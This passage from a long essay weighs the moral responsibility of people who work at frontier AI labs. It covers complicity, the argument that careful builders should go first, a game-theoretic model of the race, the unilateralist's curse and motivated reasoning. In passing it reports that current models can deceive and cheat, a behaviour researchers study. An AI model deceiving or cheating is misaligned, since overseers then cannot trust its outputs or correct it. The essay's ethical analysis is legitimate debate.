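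In another example, saving a hundred people takes all four rescuers, including you. Your equal share is only twenty-five lives, but if you leave, all one hundred die. You should stay, even if you could save fifty others elsewhere.

Harm works the same way. If a discovery needed all ten of its researchers and raised extinction risk by one percentage point, each added the full point, ten times an equal share of it. Many of their colleagues may have added nothing. Safety researchers may have negative shares. If 2,000 of the 10,000 researchers had reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, the other 8,000 would be responsible for 15% between them, or about 1 in 53,000 each.

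However, if we count only the difference each person makes, most of the risk is left out. If all 10,000 people correctly say that a replacement would do 99% of their harm, their separate effects add up to a risk of 0.1%. The total risk is still 10%, so no one is responsible for the other 9.9 percentage points.

Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thinks that asking what would happen if everybody did the same doesn't defeat this argument. The weapons scientist proposes taking a weapons job only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. If everyone followed that rule, the same amount of weapons research would happen as before.

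Parfit's solution in 1984 was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither made him worse off than he would have been anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, points out that Parfit relies mainly on intuitions about cases like this, in which people do more than enough to cause the harm. Those intuitions don't show that merely taking part in something bad is wrong in itself.

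Parfit later changed his mind, writing in the rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. X can be condemned without such an appeal because he could hardly have been certain that Y would fire and hit, so he took a serious chance of being the only killer. A researcher likewise can't be certain that a suitable replacement will turn up.

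The researcher's excuse is also weaker than X's in one respect, because X and Y both fire, whereas only one person does her job. She is more like a contract killer who accepts a job that a rival would otherwise have taken, and hardly anyone thinks the rival makes the killer innocent.

### Too small to matter

To show that small harms count, Glover imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, yet the villagers go just as hungry as before.

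Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm rather than zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that each bandit is still responsible for one villager's lunch.

In Parfit's grimmer version, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. In a New Statesman interview about the case, the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls Parfit's treatment of it contentious. One may doubt that such a torturer acts as badly as one who inflicts all the pain on a single victim. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but finds his three main arguments for this highly questionable. One of them is that a person's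 pain can lessen by too little for that person to notice.

The dispute over imperceptible effects gives frontier researchers little defense, because nobody thinks extinction would be imperceptible. Each researcher adds a small chance of an enormous harm, and comparing that contribution with the whole problem makes it look smaller than it is. For example, lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99999% would prevent 800 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion.

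A better objection is that some contributions have no effect at all. Glover contrasts a power shortage with an election. Running a heater during the shortage might lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second, but a vote affects who wins only if it makes or breaks a tie. Glover accepts that a voter who knows the result isn't close makes no difference to it, though she may still affect her party's morale.

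Building a dangerous AI system could be more like the election. The lab either manages to train the system or doesn't, and most of the staff may turn out to have been unnecessary, but they don't know beforehand which of them will be. If one contribution in 10,000 decides whether a system with a 10% extinction risk gets built, a researcher who knows nothing more about her own contribution should treat it as adding 1 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction.

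This reasoning overstates her effect if the lab can easily replace her idea with another. Suppose it has ten promising ideas for every one it can test. If she withdraws hers, the lab will test another, and the chance that hers was decisive may be far below 1 in 10,000. She can then reasonably claim to make almost no difference, though the same claim would not be reasonable from a colleague whose work must be finished before the next training run can start.

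### Taking part in what others do

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by knowingly contributing to what others do. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people can be complicit without making any difference. His example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that the city would still have burned with one fewer. Kutz holds that people who intentionally do their part in a joint project are accountable for the harm the group causes, no matter how much their own part adds.

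Dresden is an imperfect comparison, because the bombers were trying to destroy the city, whereas no ordinary AI researcher intends to take part in killing everyone. But if the wrong is exposing people to a risk they haven't accepted, researchers take part in it deliberately, because training the model creates the risk. Kutz's principle also applies only if the joint project is wrong, so someone who thinks frontier AI is a justified gamble can accept the principle and deny that it applies to her.

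In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin require a closer link between the person and the harm. They argue that an accomplice must contribute causally to the wrong. The contribution may turn out to have been unnecessary, as long as it could have been necessary. A getaway driver is still an accomplice even if the robbers could have escaped on foot.

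Lepora and Goodin also think complicity comes in degrees. The degree depends on how central the contribution is, how close it comes to the wrong and whether anyone can reverse it. The person's knowledge, freedom to refuse and sympathy with the wrongdoers' purpose matter too. They separate accomplices from people who carry out the wrong together, for whom "complicity" is too mild a word.

Even serious complicity can be justified. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers partly controlled, and so helped the killers too. Lepora and Goodin treat this complicity as a reason to leave, but one that the good of feeding refugees could outweigh.

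### Four people at a frontier lab

The chief executive of a frontier lab is more than an accomplice because he helps decide what to train and when to release it, raises the money and can order people to stop. He can't say that his part is too small to matter. He might say that the board would replace him if he stopped, or that another lab would overtake his, but he would have to be confident of both.

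Piet, the pretraining researcher, contributes directly to what makes the model dangerous. He knows this, he wants the model to be more capable, and he could work elsewhere. He bears less responsibility than the chief executive because he decides less, but he still bears far more than most of his colleagues. Being replaceable might reduce the harm he adds, but it doesn't make his contribution less central.

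Mona's safety tests are harder to judge. They make a release less dangerous, but they may also help it go ahead by reassuring managers, customers or regulators. If the lab won't release a model that fails, she can stop a bad one. She is most compromised if the lab wants a completed safety report but ignores its findings. Safety researchers can also help a lab recruit people who make models more capable, as Anthropic's reputation helped it recruit Coxon.

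Parfit imagines that you can save either one person's life or another person's arm. Somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't, but nobody else can save the arm, so you should save the arm. By the same reasoning, if other people would run Mona's tests just as well, she should look for a danger that nobody else is testing for.

The lab's office manager orders the desks and books the flights. He contributes a little and may know as much as anyone about the insiders' public estimates. But his work is remote from the danger, the lab could replace him within weeks, and his job would be much the same at an insurance company. On Kutz's view, he may still be accountable if he sees himself as doing his part in the lab's project. If so, the lab's landlord and paying customers may bear some responsibility too, so it matters how much each person bears.

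An employee's pay needn't match their responsibility for the risk. An office manager who joined an AI company early could own more shares than a new pretraining researcher. The office manager might stay only for the money and add almost nothing to the risk, while the researcher earns less but adds far more to it.

### Clean hands

Consequentialists object that avoiding complicity when doing so makes no difference is just a way of keeping one's own hands clean. On this view, the charge of selfishness would apply to the researcher who resigns, because she would be putting her own purity first.

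Glover illustrates this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is in a lake of fire, and an angel tries to pull her out with an onion she once gave to a beggar. Other sinners grab hold of her to escape too. She kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks people can be similarly possessive about their own virtue.

Glover applies the onion story to another of Williams's examples. Jim, a traveller in South America, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Glover says that if Jim can't bring himself to do it, his reluctance to kill is admirable but too strong. If Jim says he must preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people will die, Glover thinks the story's criticism applies to him.

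Williams replies that calling Jim squeamish begs the question. He argues that Jim's horror expresses his judgement that killing is wrong, and is not just an unpleasant sensation to weigh against the captives' lives. Glover answers that such feelings can be mistaken, as when an atheist feels guilty about missing church. Williams himself thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, though not about George.

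In both of Glover's examples, other people suffer because someone keeps their own hands clean. Nineteen captives die in one, and the other sinners fall back into the fire in the other. If a pretraining researcher resigns and an identical replacement does exactly the same work, she gives up her pay but nobody else is worse off, so she can't be accused of harming others to keep her hands clean. To support that accusation, a critic would have to show that the world is safer with her in the job than with the person who would replace her.

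## The argument that careful people should build it first

Dana, who does capabilities research in order to prevent disaster, would say that the world is safer with her in the job. Her reasoning is the main unselfish defence of frontier work:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever she does.
2. How safe it is depends on who builds it.
3. Safety research, and influence over other labs, require access to the best models.
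4. Her lab is more careful than its rivals.
5. So by joining it she lowers the total risk.

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true, because a careful lab is one more competitor, and competitors make each other hurry. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that the lab's care removes more risk than its presence in the race adds. Coxon thinks it is hubris to join the race on these grounds, but some people who fear AI as much as he does have joined.

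### A philosopher joins Anthropic

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the most candid version of the argument. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He then joined Anthropic to help design the document that describes how its model Claude should behave.

Carlsmith concedes most of the critics' case. He puts a double-digit probability on this technology destroying humanity's future, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause that or play an important part in it. He believes that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk, and that no private company should be in a position to impose it on everyone. He thinks the only viable kind of justification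 for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead. He adds that even this can be a bad excuse, as when people say others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action".

Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thinks labs can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can run safety research on the newest models and publish the results, show governments evidence of danger, and support regulation or a pause. He judges that this outweighs what Anthropic adds to the AI race, and says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. But he notes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would do otherwise, which might be safety work elsewhere. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to take beneficial actions that would badly hurt its business,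 and those may matter most.

Carlsmith's second argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being good for the world. As a rough rule, an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so working for a harmful company does harm. But some employees have a different effect from the company as a whole, and he gives Hubinger as an example of someone who is right to work where he does. This is a better defence of Hubinger than of Dana, because Dana works on making models more capable, which is the main thing a frontier lab does. If her lab is harmful, her work almost certainly is too.

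One reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and accused Carlsmith of ignoring the option of campaigning for a treaty to rein in the labs. Another answered that Carlsmith just weighs the objections and the replies to them differently than the first reader does. Carlsmith does discuss efforts to restrain AI development, and thinks people inside the labs can help with them. But he declined to explain how he had compared the job with his alternatives, which readers would need to know to judge his decision.

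### Whether it is coming anyway

Dario Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If one lab shut down tomorrow, the others would probably reach the same point within months. The first premise is therefore quite strong for a single company.

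The argument is much weaker when applied to all the companies together. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, but as long as they all act on that reasoning, none of them stops. Carlsmith accepts that there is a clear solution in principle, which is for everyone to hold off, under an enforced agreement, until people understand far better how to build superintelligence safely. The argument's premise is a prediction about what other people will do, and the people who make that prediction could help prove it wrong.

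Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi, a blogger who follows the labs closely, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe building is possible or how he would find out that it wasn't. Zvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that bound every country and company. If so, Amodei's case rests on the difficulty of getting everyone to agree. If not, "somebody else will build it" is not his main reason for building it.

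### Whether it matters who builds it

Amodei argues that the probability of disaster from AI development isn't fixed. Whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer chose and tested. The risk that people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

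The point about weapons is convincing, because two labs with equally capable models can put very different safeguards on them. It is less clear how much a careful builder would help with superintelligence. Carlsmith describes the most promising plan he knows of as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us. Zvi says Amodei must believe that competent management and moderate caution will be enough, since nothing else would justify his strategy.

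Care makes the most difference if alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, a careless lab will manage it too, and if it is extremely hard, a careful lab will also fail and only more time would help. Nobody knows how hard it is. A researcher who agrees with Hubinger that there is no plan yet, but still relies on the second premise, is betting that alignment is too hard for her rivals but not for her own lab.

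### Studying the best models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviours directly, and he thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

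This is a good reason to have capable models available to study, but not to build even more capable ones right away. Amodei himself uses the same point to argue for slowing down.

Some safety work can also start without more capable models. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and published the 11 answers it received in *Anonymous advice*. One expert noted that a lot of alignment research, including theory and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), doesn't depend much on more capable models.

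Another expert imagines a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and supposes that humanity lasts only five years after inventing AGI. If half the work takes half the time, researchers can do half of it in those five years, but they need ten years before AGI to do the other half. So they succeed only if AGI is at least ten years away when they begin, and anyone who brings it closer than that leaves them too little time.

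Researchers can also get access without building anything. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. Anthropic had invited METR, though, and could have chosen not to. People who need access that a company can't withdraw would need a legal right to it, because a job there wouldn't guarantee it.

Influence over other labs is harder to get from outside. Amodei's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and use competition to spread them. When a new recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also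 speeds up the field. But he adds that it works to some extent from behind, and Zvi takes this as a reason not to lead.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows what a lab's choice depends on. Two labs each decide whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 8, and if both race, each gets 4. A lab that slows down while the other races gets 2.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
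|---|---|---|
| **This lab slows** | 8 | 2 |
| **This lab races** | 10 or 6 | 4 |

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 8, and if both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4, though both would prefer 8. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because a lab that is certain its rival will slow down still gets 10 by racing instead of 8.

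If racing alone is worth 6 to a lab, it should slow down when it expects its rival to do so, because slowing down together is worth 8. It should still race if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing yields 8p + 2(1 − p) on average and racing yields 6p + 4(1 − p), so slowing is better whenever p is above one half. Once both labs consider the other that likely to slow down, neither has a reason to race.

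In an ordinary commercial race, the winner takes the market, so 10 is the natural payoff for racing alone. But an AI lab gets nothing if its winning system kills everyone. Suppose that racing alone is worth 10 if the lab survives and 0 if it doesn't, that q is the chance that it ends in extinction, and that the other payoffs already allow for the danger. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − q) on average. The prisoner's dilemma disappears only if this is below 8, the payoff when both labs slow down, which requires q to be above 20%. Even then, a lab does better by slowing down only if the chance that its rival will slow down too is, in its view, above 0.2/q. That threshold is 80% if q is 25% and 50% if q is 40%.

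So labs may keep racing even though a catastrophe would kill the winner too. On these payoffs, a lab that puts q at 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, is still in a prisoner's dilemma. At 25%, the top of his range, it should slow down only if it is at least 80% sure its rival will too. But his figures are for things going very badly overall, and racing alone could be more dangerous than that. The risk needed to end the dilemma also depends on the invented payoffs. If each lab got 9.5 from slowing down together, 10% would be enough.

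Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later, because research in the meantime would make it safer. If he is right, a lab that understood its own interests would be playing the assurance game. But labs disagree about the danger. A lab that puts q at 1% values racing alone at 9.9, so it will race. A more worried rival that knows this will race too, because racing then gets it 4 and holding back gets it 2.

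Trust can't fix this, because the worried lab would be right not to trust the other lab. This is roughly why Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own. He says some participants seem determined to charge ahead whatever anyone else does. They might change course if they saw strong evidence of danger, or if a law made racing alone less profitable.

In other cases the distrust itself may be the problem. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Zarkesh, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, thinks the company keeps developing more advanced AI largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. In the assurance game, such distrust is enough to produce a race neither side wants.

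Dana's payoffs differ from a company's because she cares about everyone's survival. The only thing she gains from her lab winning is extra safety, so she should prefer that both labs slow down. If her motives are what she says, she should welcome rules that bind her lab as tightly as they bind its rivals.

### Ten careful groups

In the game, each lab acts on a settled view of the danger, but real labs have to estimate it, and some will get it wrong. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when several groups can each take a step without the others' agreement. Even if every group judges the step honestly, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens.

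Suppose ten groups consider a step that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead, even though none of them is reckless. One of the 80,000 Hours experts similarly argues that if several secretive labs all believe they can be trusted with dangerous research, the one most mistaken about its own safety destroys the world.

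Now suppose that some especially careful people found an eleventh group, with only a 5% chance of making the mistake.

| Groups deciding | Chance that at least one takes the dangerous step |
|---|---|
| The original ten, each with a 10% chance of error | 65% |
| The ten plus the careful newcomer | 67% |
| The same eleven, if the newcomer's example cuts the others' chance of error to 9% | 63% |
| The same eleven, if competition raises the others' chance of error to 11% | 70% |

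The careful group makes things slightly worse if it doesn't change how the other labs behave. Even a newcomer that never made a mistake would leave the danger at 65%, because the other ten labs would be as risky as before. To bring the total below 65%, the newcomer with a 5% chance of error has to lower each of the other labs' chance from 10% to about 9.5%. The fourth premise therefore matters less than it seems, because the total danger depends much less on how careful Dana's lab is than on whether it makes the other labs more careful or more hurried.

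Real labs hire from one another and use similar methods, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them took the step would be only 10%. But their agreement that something was safe would also be less reassuring.

Requiring groups to agree before they act greatly reduces this risk. If a group may act only when at least one other group also judges the step safe, the 65% chance falls to 26%. If six of the ten must agree, it falls to about 1 in 6,800, as long as their errors are independent. But requiring agreement will also sometimes block a safe step that would have done a lot of good.

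80,000 Hours similarly advises people considering a job at a lab, "Don't be a unilateralist," and suggests talking to others who worry about the risks. A researcher who asks only her future colleagues will learn little, because they have already decided that working there is a good idea.

### What the labs have done

Some of the Race to the Top can be checked against the labs' actions. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, then called for similar steps across the industry. This is the clearest recent example of a safety practice spreading from one lab to another,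 and the promise spread quickly.

The labs have delivered less consistently. Zvi says that they are giving evaluators access but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Still, METR published a significant finding in November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. That finding alarms people who worry about recursive self-improvement, though investors may well have welcomed it.

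Anthropic has also made choices that probably cost it money. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), it held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, for four months and turned away Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei thinks the delay used up a good part of a several-month lead.

Other parts of Anthropic's record are less encouraging. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors thought the company had committed itself to not pushing the frontier, which it now plainly does, though he adds that it once took costly steps to avoid doing so. Critics have also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. After one change, the safeguards against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, no longer had to cover theft by employees who already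 had access to them. Carlsmith had not examined these changes closely and thought they might be reasonable, but he took them as a warning about relying on policies that a company can rewrite, especially as competition gets fiercer.

Those changes came before 2026. In June 2026, Anthropic first pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did too, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches. On 30 November, Amodei dropped that condition and announced that Anthropic was slowing down by itself.

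He said the company had put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and better protect the weights. No incident had caused the delay, and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

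A six-week pause is a real sacrifice if the next lab is only three months behind, because it gives up about half the lead. But Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. Smaller-scale research continues during the pause and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has also kept updating its top models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

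Outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock market filing on 26 October, which listed it among the risks to the business. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. It also notes that investors did not treat the delay as bad for the company. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day.

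We don't yet know whether the other labs will follow. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but this was a policy proposal, not a delay of their own. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. By slowing down alone, Anthropic has shown that a lab can be somewhat more cautious than its rivals without giving up too much, but the Race to the Top requires the rivals to become more cautious too.

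### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

Even if a lab does more good than harm, not every job in it does. In its 2023 career review, 80,000 Hours says that a careful lab at the frontier could be a huge force for good, but that advancing AI capabilities is probably harmful overall. It therefore tells readers to avoid certain jobs unless they feel extremely good about the lab. These include marketing, fundraising, and making the training of very large models more efficient, which is what many pretraining researchers do.

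Dana could reply with arguments from the same review. Faster progress by today's labs might keep less cautious ones from entering the field. Slower progress might create problems later, because computing power would keep growing and somebody could use it to make a sudden leap. 80,000 Hours takes both points seriously but gives more weight to the time lost through faster progress.

One commenter on the review compared working at a lab to joining the Manhattan Project after calculating a 10% chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. A member of 80,000 Hours replied that a careful AI project, unlike the bomb, might substantially reduce the risk of human extinction. The distinction is fair in theory, but it applies only to a lab that is careful enough, and 80,000 Hours said it did not feel confident enough to recommend any particular lab.

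The anonymous experts disagree about who should take capabilities jobs. One says that junior staff will probably do more good with the skills they learn than harm through their small contribution. Another would generally favour such a job for a very senior person who will lobby for safety from inside, but would advise a junior person against it unless she is there to learn and stays close to people who worry about the risk. A third thinks so much money is pushing capabilities forward that a few more worried researchers would hardly speed up progress. A fourth considers it unacceptable to publish any capabilities advances, because the whole field then builds on them.

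Safety researchers can do harm too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the lab trains it to produce the kind they prefer. The technique began partly as a way to make models follow human intentions, but it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use, which brought more money into the race. One of the experts defends such work, arguing that it makes a model more useful without greatly improving its understanding of the world, where most of the danger lies. Another warns that even a pure improvement in safety can backfire if it hides signs of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

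An earlier launch can easily cancel the benefit of one safety job. Suppose Mona's tests lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, which prevents 800 expected deaths. Suppose also that the total risk is 10% and that safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, the rate used earlier in Bostrom's timing model. A year's delay then prevents about 80 million expected deaths, or roughly 150 a minute. If Mona's tests bring the launch forward by more than about five minutes, they cause more expected deaths than they prevent, leaving aside anyone saved by earlier cures.

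Nobody can measure a researcher's effect on the launch date to within five minutes, so this doesn't show that Mona should resign. But it does mean she can't justify her job just by calling it safety work. Her justification is much stronger if her tests can stop a launch, because then they can also delay it by far more than five minutes.

Dana has to be right about more things than Mona does. Suppose she puts a 25% chance on being badly wrong about the race. If her work prevents 800 expected deaths when she is right and causes 800 when she is wrong, it still saves 400 lives on average. But if being wrong would cause 2,400 deaths, her expected benefit is zero, and if it would cause more, she should stay out. That is quite possible, because she can't take back an idea that makes training cheaper once it has spread to less careful labs. She could avoid most of this risk by doing safety research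 at the same company, as more than 100 of Anthropic's technical staff are starting to do.

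## How pay, pride and belonging can bend a judgement

A researcher who joins a frontier lab to make it safer has to estimate things nobody can measure, such as how careful rival labs are and how much her own work speeds up the race. If her estimates lean towards whatever lets her keep her job, she can serve her own interests while sincerely believing she is acting for everyone's good. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants to be true. People rarely notice they are doing it, because it feels like ordinary thinking.

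Suppose a researcher reads two essays, one arguing that her lab slows the AI race and the other that it speeds the race up. She enjoys the first and moves on. The second worries her, so she checks it closely and finds a mistake. She might well have found one in the first if she had checked it as closely. She hasn't lied to herself, but after she has read a few hundred essays this way, her opinion may have shifted a long way in her lab's favour.

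Small distortions in judgement matter a lot because the case for joining a careful lab needs five separate premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 33%. If a researcher rates each at 90% instead, she will put that chance at 59%. Ten points of optimism on each premise, which no colleague could prove wrong, make an argument that probably fails look like one that probably succeeds. Unlike an engineer who overestimates the strength of a beam and sees it bend, she may not find out that she was too optimistic about the AI race until it is too late.

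Money is the obvious source of such optimism, but pride and belonging can also produce it. Someone who has given years to a project wants it to have been worthwhile, and her closest friends may be colleagues who would take her resignation as an accusation. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a paper on how people avoid inconvenient moral knowledge, points out that biased beliefs are much easier to keep when all of a person's peers share them.

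### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had students choose how to divide money with a stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gave each $5. When students could see all the amounts, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

Other students could see only their own payoffs. The stranger's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case A was better for both. Students could find out which by clicking a button, for free, but about half didn't. Among those whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, everyone who stayed ignorant took the $6, and the overall share choosing B fell to 37%.

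Participants may have avoided finding out only because clicking was a nuisance. Larson and Capra (2009) tested this by having students open one of two folders, so that finding out took no more effort than not finding out. They also made the choices anonymous, so that even the researchers couldn't tell who had chosen what. The result held up, though the study had only 54 students, and only half of them made the choices.

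| Study | Generous when told the consequences | Generous when they could avoid knowing | Avoided knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 37% | About half |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Meta-analysis of similar experiments | 55% | 39% | 40% |

The meta-analysis *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. In the combined data, the fall in generosity is less than half as large as in the original experiment, but still substantial.

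Some of the people who didn't look may have been confused or distracted, but Linh Vu gives evidence in a summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that this doesn't explain every case. People who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were simply told. If distraction were the only reason for not looking, the two groups should have been about equally generous.

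Vu's figures also allow a rough estimate of how the people who chose not to know would have behaved if told. About 60% of people looked, and about 62% of those were generous. If they would have done the same when told, they account for 37 percentage points of the 55% who were generous in the fully informed group. The other 18 points would then come from the 40% who preferred not to know, so about 45% of them would have shared equally if told. These people have some concern for others, but they take the money when they can avoid the facts.

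Moradi and Nesterov suggest a less damning explanation for some of this behaviour, which is that some people avoid information to spare themselves a painful choice. They reversed the experiment by showing people the stranger's payoff and letting them choose whether to see their own. In this version, 34% chose not to look, and 85% of those picked the option that was better for the stranger, so they weren't looking for an excuse to be selfish.

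People can also keep looking for evidence until they find what they want. In *Motivated Information Acquisition*, people received evidence bit by bit about which of two options would hurt someone else, and only some of them stood to gain from one of the options. Those who stood to gain tended to keep gathering evidence while their preferred option looked harmful, and to stop once it looked harmless. A researcher does much the same if she reads critics of her lab only until she finds a good reply to them.

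### Seeing fairness from one side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which students all read the same file from a real lawsuit. An injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly made each student the plaintiff or the defendant, and paid them extra if they correctly guessed what the real judge had awarded. Despite this incentive to be accurate, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants'.

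The students then tried to settle the case. When they knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. The bias therefore seems to arise mostly during the reading, when people who already have a side give more weight to the facts that favour it.

Professionals do this too. When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania negotiated over pay, each side compared local salaries with those in similar districts. The districts that the unions considered similar paid about 2.4% more than the ones the boards chose.

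Warning the students about the bias didn't help. They expected their opponents to be biased but left their own predictions as they were. But making them write down the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%.

### Good deeds as permission

Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the idea that people who think of themselves as good feel free to behave worse. In an experiment by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), 46 students wrote stories about themselves using flattering words such as "generous", unflattering words such as "selfish", or neutral words, and could then donate to charity. Those who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for neutral words and $5.30 for unflattering ones.

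The evidence for this has not held up well, so a critic of AI researchers shouldn't rely on it to judge a lab whose staff think they are saving the world. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg tried three times to reproduce the result, once with 940 people, and failed each time. In 2015 they pooled 91 studies of moral licensing in general and found a fairly small average effect, about a third of a standard deviation. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this, the effect shrank to about half that size by one method and to nothing by another.

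### From students to AI researchers

No published study seems to have run these experiments on people at frontier labs, so applying their results to AI researchers is partly guesswork. The students were playing for a few dollars, while a researcher may have millions at stake. That might make her more biased or make her think much harder.

The experiments on avoiding information don't fit people like Hubinger well, because they study the danger for a living and talk about it in public. They also can't press a button to learn whether their work will hurt anyone, as participants in the experiments could. If they avoid anything, it is more likely a narrower question, such as how much their own project speeds up the race, or what people at other labs would say about it.

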